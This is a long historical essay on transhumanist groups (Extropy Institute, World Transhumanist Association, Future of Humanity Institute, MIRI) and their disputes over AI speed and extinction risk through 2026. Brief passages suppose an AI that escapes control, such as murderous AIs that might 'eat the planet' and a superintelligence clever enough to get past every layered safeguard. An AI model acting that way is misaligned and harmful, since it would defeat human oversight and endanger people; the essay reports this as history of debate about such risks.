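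Some sympathetic observers doubted the official account. *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006), a blog post at History News Network, regretted that an intriguing libertarian organisation was "declaring 'victory'" and shutting down. Fight Aging!'s *Chapter's End* called the announcement a "post-hoc official stamp" on something that had ended a few years earlier, when it became clear that the institute would not try to expand as the Foresight Institute had.

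But the same writer agreed that the institute had achieved its original goals, and had told More and Vita-More so around the time More wrote the proactionary principle. The writer cared most about life extension, which people had once discussed only in small groups and which now appeared on the evening news. The board's claim was fair by that measure, but it would have been absurd as a claim about superintelligence, because in 2006 nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would not kill people.

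The institute had also never had much money. *ExI memberships*, an October 2000 message apparently by More, thanked members whose contributions had kept the institute running. It offered a free extra year to anyone who had missed the last conference and felt they had not received enough for their fee. The writer hoped for a new era in which the institute would depend less on him.

Years later, a writer at Roots of Progress, a newsletter about the history of progress, suggested that the Extropians had disbanded without directly accomplishing much. More replied that two graduate students "with no money" had started the institute, before Silicon Valley gave millions to organisations that grew out of the movement. He named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the participants, and credited Extropians with developing AI and creating Bitcoin. Some of this is generous, since nobody has established who created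 Bitcoin, though Hal Finney, an Extropian, was one of its first users.

More's point about money is more convincing. A donor who cared mainly about AI could now give to the Singularity Institute, and one who cared about ageing could pay for research on it. The Extropy Institute had brought these interests together when each had few supporters, and it had less to offer once each had its own organisation. *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (Yudkowsky, 2006), posted to the Extropians' own list in April, advertised a conference on superintelligence that took place ten days after Vita-More announced the closure.

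Members were still posting to the list in February 2011, when Fred, in *Call To Libertarians*, recalled the books that its early members in Silicon Valley had read.

### An association for every kind of transhumanist

Bostrom and David Pearce, a British utilitarian philosopher, founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. According to *A history of transhumanist thought* (Bostrom, 2005), the association was meant to serve transhumanists of every political persuasion. The founders also hoped to make transhumanism academically respectable and free it from the "cultishness" some critics saw in its earlier gatherings.

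The association had little formal structure until 2001, when Bostrom met James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, and the philosopher Mark Walker. Hughes became secretary and did much of the organising. According to the association's own history, which a blogger copied in *Give me that new time "religion* (2007), it adopted a constitution and incorporated as a nonprofit in 2002. By about 2005 it had roughly 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work.

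Many of these people were also Extropians. In January 2002, Yudkowsky mentioned in *WTA anti-Transhumanist Views* that he sat on the World Transhumanist Association's ten-member Executive Committee, its equivalent of a board. He also helped edit the second version of the association's *Transhumanist FAQ*, to which nearly a hundred people from the two organisations contributed. By 2006 More and Vita-More were the association's honorary vice-chairs, and the Extropy Institute was an affiliate.

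Hughes was the main source of friction. In January 2002 Yudkowsky (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, quoted to the list the abstract of Hughes's essay on transhumanist politics. In the abstract, Hughes wrote that transhumanism had to distance itself from its "anarcho-capitalist roots". More (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, complained that much of the essay was still slanted after Hughes had removed several errors. The next day More (2002), in *Politics of Transhumanism, Singularitarianism and Nazis*, said that his own views often sounded libertarian but that he cared more about results than ideology. He had by then moved some way from his early politics. The original extropian principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that good arrangements arise without central direction, and he had replaced it with "open society".

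Hughes answered in *Politics of transhumanism and the WTA* that he had expressed socialist views on the Extropians list for eight years and been "routinely flamed". He still asked the Extropy Institute to join the association as an affiliate. When people wondered whether Hughes spoke for the association, Yudkowsky replied that he did not know yet.

The argument resumed four months before the institute closed, in a thread called *JAMES HUGHES SHOULD RESIGN*. It had moved on to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and wars in Latin America by the time BillK (2006) joined in. Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, responded with the results of two membership surveys. Among members who answered, 23% chose a libertarian label and 14% a socialist one in 2003, compared with 22% and 17% in 2005. Adding liberals, Greens and other progressives to the socialists brought the left to 35% in 2003 and 38%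 in 2005. So the association was not the socialist group its critics alleged, though it was less libertarian than the Extropians had been in an earlier poll.

This dispute could have become one about AI. Bostrom thought the main difference between extropian transhumanism and Hughes's "democratic transhumanism" was that Hughes wanted governments to do much more to make new technologies safe and share their benefits. A week after the Extropy Institute announced its closure, Hughes (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, strongly agreed with another list member that people discussing superintelligence had paid too little attention to regulation. Hibbard had taken the same position, and Yudkowsky had opposed it.

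Yudkowsky and Hughes belonged to the same association, so their disagreement about regulating AI cannot explain why there were two organisations. Opinions about the singularity also did not follow the political division closely. In his 2013 IEET essay *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, Hughes reported a survey in which 58% of radical leftists supported singularitarianism, compared with 45% of everyone else. If AI had separated Hughes's allies from the libertarians, the left should have been more sceptical.

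### Three versions of a declaration

Extropians also helped write the association's founding statement of principles. Bostrom posted a draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998), to the Extropians list on 27 March and thanked More, Vita-More, Leitl and den Otter, among others, for their comments. On 8 April, in *Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), he announced a version that would "have to do for now". The association revised it in 2002, and in March 2009 its board adopted a substantially new text, which appears in Baily, Sandberg and colleagues' *The Transhumanist Declaration* (2009).

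The table compares the clauses that bear on risk. The first column uses the March 1998 draft.

| Subject | 1998 | 2002 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | It would be tragic if intelligent life went extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. | Same. | Humanity faces serious risks, especially from misuse of new technologies, and could lose most or all of what people value. |
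| Bans | Openness to technology offers a better chance of benefiting from it than prohibition does. | Same. | No equivalent clause. |
| Lost benefits | It would be tragic if "ill-motivated technophobia" and unnecessary prohibitions prevented them. | Same, without "ill-motivated". | People should consider how to reduce risks and speed up beneficial uses. |
| Research | People should make a serious effort to understand future technologies and their long-term consequences. | Research should be systematic. | People should study both the opportunities and the risks. |
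| Priorities | None. | None. | Reducing existential risks is urgent and needs heavy funding, as do health, the relief of suffering, and better foresight and wisdom. |
| Decisions | People need forums for rational debate and a society able to carry out responsible decisions. | Same. | Policymakers should also take risks seriously and consider future generations. |
| Individual freedom | People have a moral right to use technology to extend their abilities. | Same, with reproduction included. | Individuals should have wide personal choice. |
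| Artificial minds | Technology may overcome their limitations. | Their well-being matters. | Their well-being matters. |

The 1998 Transhumanist Declaration mentioned extinction to balance its warning about prohibitions. People could sign it whether they feared regulation or extinction more. Leitl and den Otter, who both argued elsewhere for delaying AI, contributed to it. The 2002 revision hardly changed this balance.

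By 2009 the text no longer included the argument against bans, and reducing existential risk came first in a list of priorities. The remark that some disastrous scenarios are drastic and others subtle shows Bostrom's influence, since it matches his distinction between bangs and whimpers. In 2002 one contributor to *The Politics of Transhumanism* had complained that by claiming a moral right to transform oneself, the association had adopted the Extropians' libertarian position under another name. The new version addressed this complaint by favouring personal choice without calling it a right.

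No version named AI as a danger. Artificial minds appeared only as things people might improve or as beings whose welfare mattered. The 2009 emphasis on misuse also suits weapons better than AI, where Yudkowsky feared accidents more.

The new clauses did not contradict More's proactionary principle either, because they were about what people should fund and the principle was about what people should be allowed to do. A transhumanist could support generous funding for AI safety and still insist that critics prove their case before anyone restricted AI.

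Bostrom came much closer to contradicting More, whose principle put the burden of proof on critics. In his 2005 essay, Bostrom discussed a proposal by three bioethicists to make inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity. He rejected their fears about genetics, but thought it might be such a crime to build something able to destroy the human race, "such as a superintelligent machine", without a thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features. He therefore put the burden of proof for such a machine on its builders.

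This was a real disagreement about AI between the leading thinkers of the two organisations, but the association never made Bostrom's condition part of its Declaration. Max More also had less reason to want the condition, because in 1998 he had doubted that superintelligence would arrive suddenly. Prisco, an Italian transhumanist who recently discussed the subject with More, reports that More doubts today's large language models will lead to superintelligence.

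### What the association did about existential risk

The association contributed most through its journal, which began as the *Journal of Transhumanism* and was renamed the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In 2002 it published Bostrom's "Existential Risks", the paper that introduced the term. It helped that transhumanists had their own journal, since an ordinary academic one might have hesitated to publish the paper.

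In *Natasha Interviews Dr. James Hughes, PhD* (Devine, 2006), Hughes described the World Transhumanist Association's three core programmes. The first sought legal protection for people's control over their bodies and minds, along with rights for great apes. The second lobbied for research on ageing, and the third encouraged better portrayals of human enhancement in films and books. The plans included a conference at the United Nations, letter-writing, pamphlets and boycotts of offensive television programmes. None of the listed goals or activities dealt with existential risk.

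Devine also asked what people would do with artificial minds that became murderous. Hughes said that singularity AIs might "flit off into the galaxy, or try to eat the planet." He thought most transhumanists would hold them responsible for crimes like any other intelligent person, so society would have to work out how to punish or rehabilitate them. This makes sense for a machine about as powerful as a human being, but it would be no help after a machine had destroyed the planet. Hughes approached the subject very differently from Yudkowsky, who was trying to prevent the first such crime.

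The membership surveys give some evidence of what ordinary members expected. *H+ and Religion* (Hughes 2007) reported that more than 1,100 people had answered the 2004 and 2005 surveys, which asked about beliefs and religion. One aim was to find ten statements people could use to decide whether they were transhumanists. In the third survey, released in January 2008, almost a third of respondents predicted that new technologies would cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040".

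Jesse Reynolds of the Center for Genetics and Society, the association's regular opponent, concluded from this answer in *Transhumanists as Nihilists* (2008) that a large minority of transhumanists were happy to promote technologies they expected to have terrible results. He also noted that only 46% thought humans and posthumans could live together in one society, and took this to mean that most expected serious conflict.

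He read too much into both figures. A "cataclysmic" upheaval could still leave people better off, and the other 54% may have included many undecided people. People who expect an upheaval also have a good reason to join an organisation that might influence it. Still, the survey suggests that only a minority expected a sudden break in history, even among committed transhumanists. That may help explain why the association spent its time on drug laws and ageing.

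The association also had little money. At the end of 2006, in IEET's *Considerations on the development of the transhumanist movement*, Giulio Prisco pointed out that one of the movement's opponents, the Center for Genetics and Society, had ten full-time staff and a yearly budget of almost $1 million. He asked readers to imagine what a transhumanist organisation could do with that much. The association's volunteers could publish a paper on extinction, but it could not pay anyone to study the problem for years.

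The association started *h+ Magazine* in 2008 and took the name Humanity+ at about the same time. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ and the Transhumanist Declaration* dates the change to 2009, but a notice republished by the Lifeboat Foundation used "Humanity Plus" for a conference in November 2008. The day before that conference, the Lifeboat Foundation, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) held a seminar on threats to humanity's future. Bostrom chaired the IEET, a think tank, and Hughes ran it. Humanity+ and the Singularity Institute co-sponsored the larger conference but not the seminar.

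Humanity+ did not take sides on who should build AI. SourceWatch lists Bostrom, Hughes, More and Vita-More among the group's notable members, but also Goertzel and the Singularity Institute's Michael Vassar.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom gave existential risk a better home in 2005, when he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford University's philosophy faculty. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the institute studied big questions about humanity's prospects, including the worst dangers people face. It closed in April 2024, blaming "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty.

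Existential risk became part of the Future of Humanity Institute's regular work. The website for its *Global Catastrophic Risks* project lists such risks as one of four research programmes. In July 2008 the institute held a four-day conference in Oxford and launched a book of essays edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, with a foreword by Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. The speakers discussed nuclear terrorism, asteroids and insurance as well as the transhumanists' usual subjects. IEET's *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008) welcomed CNN's "extraordinarily warm" coverage, which mentioned that badly designed superintelligent machines might cause human extinction.

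Yudkowsky and Hughes both spoke on the second day. Yudkowsky's talk was called "Rationally Considering the End of the World". Hughes, who distrusted predictions of sudden doom or salvation, gave a talk called "Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases".

In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres describe the first wave of existential risk studies as explicitly transhumanist, and Bostrom had worked out his ideas among Extropians. But a scientist worried about asteroids or pandemics could now attend a conference at Oxford without taking a position on cryonics, uploading or Max More's principles.

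## Why the disagreement stayed out of public view until the 2020s

Nobody hid the disagreement. The Extropians list and SL4 had public archives, and Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued on blogs. In April 2006, in the comments on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension website Fight Aging!, Kip Werking asked why the Singularity Institute wanted to hasten something that its supporters thought more likely than not to be a disaster. Tyler Emerson, then the institute's executive director, answered that the institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was viable, and to build it only if it was. Werking then quoted the institute's website, which still gave its mission as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson admitted that some of the site was four or five years out of date.

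Anyone curious could follow the argument, but the two sides had no names, few people were asking a government to do anything, and reporters had trouble telling the sides apart. The science journalist John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken him for a disciple of Kurzweil. The press did know about the singularity. According to *Singularity Summit*, a page by the institute now called MIRI, *Time* magazine covered the institute's 2010 conference in a front-page article.

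There are at least five possible explanations, and they differ about when the quarrel should have become public.

| Possible explanation | When the quarrel should have become public |
|---|---|
| Nobody could build an AGI, so nothing depended on the answer. | When AI began to look powerful, around 2022 |
| Both sides meant to build a superintelligence. | When one side gave up on building, also around 2022 |
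| They had the same opponents. | When those opponents lost influence, around 2009 |
| They shared conferences and donors. | When they stopped sharing them, between 2012 and 2015 |
| The cautious side talked mainly on its own forums. | When it started addressing everyone else, in 2023 |

### Before anyone could build one

While nobody could build an AGI, governments had nothing to ban and companies had no product to defend. Even people who took the danger seriously could put it aside. According to the forum post *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, Thiel, the institute's best-known early donor, thought the issue was real but was less worried than Elon Musk because AGI seemed very distant.

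Werking stayed out of it for a different reason. He said he would neither speed up the singularity nor delay it, because his contribution would be as worthless as one vote in a presidential election. This is a poor argument when the stakes are high enough, since a one-in-a-million chance of saving six billion people would save 6,000 lives on average. His better reason was that he could not tell whether haste or delay was safer. If pushing for haste is as likely to lose 6,000 lives as to save them, it has no expected benefit.

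AGI seemed far off, which explains why outsiders paid little attention, but Leitl, den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about it as though their lives depended on the answer. Nor does this explain why the disagreement stayed out of public view in the mid-2010s, when the danger of AI became news even though no laboratory was close to AGI. Newspapers reported on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon, but they did not find a fight over how fast to develop AGI.

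### Two groups of builders

Both sides wanted to build the same machine and argued about its design, which outsiders seldom care about. In January 2015 Musk, Bostrom and DeepMind's founders all signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter called for research to make AI safe as well as capable, so people could sign it without choosing between building AI and stopping.

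The Singularity Institute also had little reason to alarm the public, because it still hoped to build its own AI. In the 2006 press release that Yudkowsky forwarded to the Extropians, the institute gave its main goal as ensuring "the creation of beneficial AI". Six years later, according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), it set aside most of the money from selling its conference for a "Friendly AI team".

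The institute's critics mostly wanted an AGI too. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which looks for the most effective charities. His 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend donating to the institute. He imagined that the institute had designed a Friendly AI, written what it believed was an airtight argument for the AI's safety, and had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes. He also suspected that the institute's arguments would increase the danger if people accepted them.

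Karnofsky's alternative was an AGI that worked as a "tool", like Google Maps, which compares possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. An "agent" would do the same calculation and then carry out the plan itself. Karnofsky wanted programmers to leave out that last step so that people could examine an AGI's advice before acting on it. Billy Brown had suggested something similar in 1998. Karnofsky saw that programmers might build agents anyway to gain power, and thought security measures should stop them. This hinted at a policy, but his main proposal was still a safer kind of AGI, even though he thought the institute's plan was more than 90% likely to end in disaster.

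In April 2022 Yudkowsky announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy because he no longer expected humanity to solve the alignment problem, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want. Within a year he was asking the world to stop developing advanced AI.

This timing fits both explanations, because AI became impressive around the time Yudkowsky gave up, and its progress was one of his reasons for despair. Earlier events help to tell the two explanations apart. In 2001 Leitl wanted nobody to build an AI, but the press paid no attention. By 2015 the press was interested, but the famous people who were worried about AI wanted to build it safely. A public quarrel seems to have needed both a technology that outsiders took seriously and a prominent group that wanted nobody to build it.

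### The Singularity Summits and Peter Thiel's money

Shared opponents are a weaker explanation. Critics such as Kass and McKibben did draw the transhumanist organisations together, but President Obama dissolved the council Kass had chaired in 2009, and the row over Goertzel's "Scary Idea" the next year still stayed on blogs. The transhumanists did not always unite against their critics, either. McKibben and Max More both spoke at the first Singularity Summit in May 2006.

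The institute founded the Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel. The first, at Stanford, was free, and its sponsors included Thiel's hedge fund, Kurzweil's website and the biotechnology company United Therapeutics. The second Summit, in San Francisco, cost $50 and opened with a party at Thiel's house. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* reports perhaps a hundred guests there. Later Summits alternated between New York and the Bay Area and regularly drew more than 800 people. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists one every year until 2012.

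The organisers of the Singularity Summit put every side on the same stage. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes a 2006 talk by Bostrom on existential risk. In 2007 Goertzel spoke on "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try" and Yudkowsky on "The Challenge of Friendly AI". In 2010 Hassabis presented a new approach to AGI, and Legg, Goertzel and Yudkowsky sat on a panel with the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby.

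In the announcement of the first Summit, Todd Davies of Stanford said that some people worked to hasten the singularity while others considered it unlikely or "even dangerous and undesirable". Kurzweil was to ask whether the takeoff would be hard or soft, and Yudkowsky how to shape an intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. But no speaker was listed to ask whether people should slow AI development, so the audience would have heard several forecasts without having to choose a policy.

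Thiel supported most of these groups at once. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists a total of $1,627,000 from his foundation. Emerson said that Thiel became involved partly because he was impressed by Yudkowsky's work. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported that Thiel was backing a $400,000 matching challenge for research on "safe, stable self-improving systems". Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) reported that Kurzweil had joined the Singularity Institute's board at about the same time.

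Thiel also held a fundraising event in 2010 for eight organisations, among them the Singularity Institute, Humanity+ and Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about fast-moving technologies. According to Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, his foundation would match each guest's gifts up to $1,000 per organisation. The reporter estimated that 200 people came, so Thiel could have owed as much as

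200 × 8 × $1,000 = $1.6 million.

He was also one of DeepMind's first investors, so the same man was paying people who feared AGI and people who were building it.

The two sides kept arguing while they shared a stage and Thiel's money, which suggests they weren't keeping quiet to please him. Goertzel published his essay on the "Scary Idea" in October 2010, less than three months after sharing a panel with Yudkowsky and a few weeks before Thiel held his fundraising event. The shared stage and money may have made the argument harder for outsiders to notice. A reporter at a Summit would have seen one movement with Kurzweil as its star, so Horgan's mistake was understandable.

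Thiel came to see a division too. In 2013 he spoke at the first summit of the effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, according to *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*. But in a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed in New Savanna's *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he said that by 2015 the institute's people no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast as before. He thought they had gone from transhumanism to "something Luddite", and read out the "Death with Dignity" announcement as confirmation.

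Thiel remembered the early institute as more cheerful than it was. In the 2006 thread, Michael Anissimov, defending the institute, said everyone was "horribly afraid" of a disaster and that they spent much of their time arguing that one was more likely than not. Still, Werking had formed much the same impression as Thiel from the institute's website.

MIRI now lists Thiel's foundation among its past contributors. Its largest supporter is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of Karnofsky's GiveWell and has given $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much as Thiel. By Thiel's account, he lost confidence in the institute about eight years before he said so at Oxford, so the loss of a common donor did not by itself start a public fight.

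### LessWrong and a new name

The cautious side had been building its own online community. Yudkowsky began writing on Overcoming Bias in 2006, and LessWrong opened in 2009. His long series of essays there, the Sequences, taught readers how to reason about evidence and probability as well as about AI.

In August 2025, Zack Davis, who writes on LessWrong, told the *New York Times* reporter Cade Metz why Yudkowsky taught a way of thinking before trying to persuade people about AI. Davis thought most people first compared the singularity to religion, so Yudkowsky had to "back up." He argued that this approach appealed to engineers more than Kurzweil's promises of immortality did. That is plausible, but Davis was describing a community he belonged to, and Kurzweil also had many readers.

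On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit from the Singularity Institute, along with the institute's name and web address. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. He told supporters that after twelve years spent largely on "movement-building", the institute had enough supporters to concentrate on research. On 30 January MIRI (2013) announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said it had made the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. A reader quoted in *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* approved because "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

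The institute had therefore given its largest public event to the enthusiasts, and its supporters argued mostly on a forum, LessWrong. Karnofsky chose to publish his criticism there and not on GiveWell's blog, because he believed everyone interested would see it on LessWrong. Anyone could read the forum, but he evidently did not expect GiveWell's other readers to care.

This is good evidence that the argument had a small audience, but weaker evidence that the separate forum was the reason. The audience had been even smaller in 2001, when both sides still used the Extropians list. The forum may have mattered more later, because by 2023 many of the people who wanted speed had never spent years arguing with Yudkowsky by email, as Goertzel and Max More had.

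### The quarrel becomes public

In 2022 a group of people on Twitter began calling themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a play on "effective altruism". The best known used the name Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. The group wanted AI to advance as fast as possible and regarded regulation as the main threat. They called people who feared AI would cause human extinction "doomers", so both sides now had names. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people who had never heard of the Extropians could try an AI.

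In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, which Musk again signed. This one asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. Two of the institute's founders, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, had spoken at the 2011 Summit.

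Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, in *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt, with a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. He wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This answered the objection about enforcement that he had put to Leitl in 2002. But it relied on countries agreeing to back a treaty with force, an agreement he had once thought hopeless.

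George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the first iPhone, debated Yudkowsky in August 2023 and argued that AI would not suddenly become unstoppable. Hotz had apparently learned from Yudkowsky's early writing. The recommendation site Upcarta records that in July he included Yudkowsky's *Staring into the Singularity* in a collection called "Five links that shaped how I think", though this third-party record is weaker evidence than a statement by Hotz would be. It suggests that Yudkowsky's early case for speed still had readers after he had rejected it, but one programmer's reading list cannot show that the accelerationists got their ideas from him.

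Yudkowsky had wanted to keep the singularity away from the public in 1999, but in September 2025 he and Soares appealed to the public with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute, told Metz the following month that they had written it because he and Yudkowsky had found cab drivers and shop workers more receptive to the argument than educated people, who tended to treat extinction as part of the natural order.

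In an unfriendly review for the *New Statesman*, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) argued that the book was really about its author's fear of death. Even if that were true, it would not be evidence of whether a superintelligence would kill people.

On 9 January 2026 Yudkowsky met More, Vita-More and Anders Sandberg online to argue about it again. Peter Voss introduced the discussion, and Kurzweil contributed a recorded interview. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account by a writer who says he belongs to the transhumanist camp.

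More stressed the danger of doing without AGI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI might help. He had used the same argument against Joy in 2000. Yudkowsky held that anyone who built a superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone, because nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's language models. He called Friendly AI a failed project. He wanted a treaty that the United States and China would be prepared to enforce by bombing data centres in countries that broke it. He said he would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if it caused a conventional war.

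Mindplex does not identify which of the others made each of the remaining arguments. These included arguments for relying on several imperfect safeguards at once, and for building defences such as vaccines against engineered diseases instead of trying to control everything. Layered safeguards help only if they do not all fail for the same reason. If each of three independent safeguards misses a tenth of the dangers, together they miss one in a thousand, but an AI clever enough to get past one might get past them all. Legg and Nesov had disagreed about something close to this in 2008. Sandberg and Yudkowsky also discussed the origin of the paperclip maximiser, and each thought he might have invented it. Vita-More said "We're not aligned" after observing that they were all good people who had known one another for decades.

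By then, the companies building the most powerful systems were also discussing speed in public. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and called for federal legislation. The same day, OpenAI proposed an adjustable limit on how far a superintelligence could surpass human intelligence. It also said, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), that it would rather never build one than give up human control over the future to do so.
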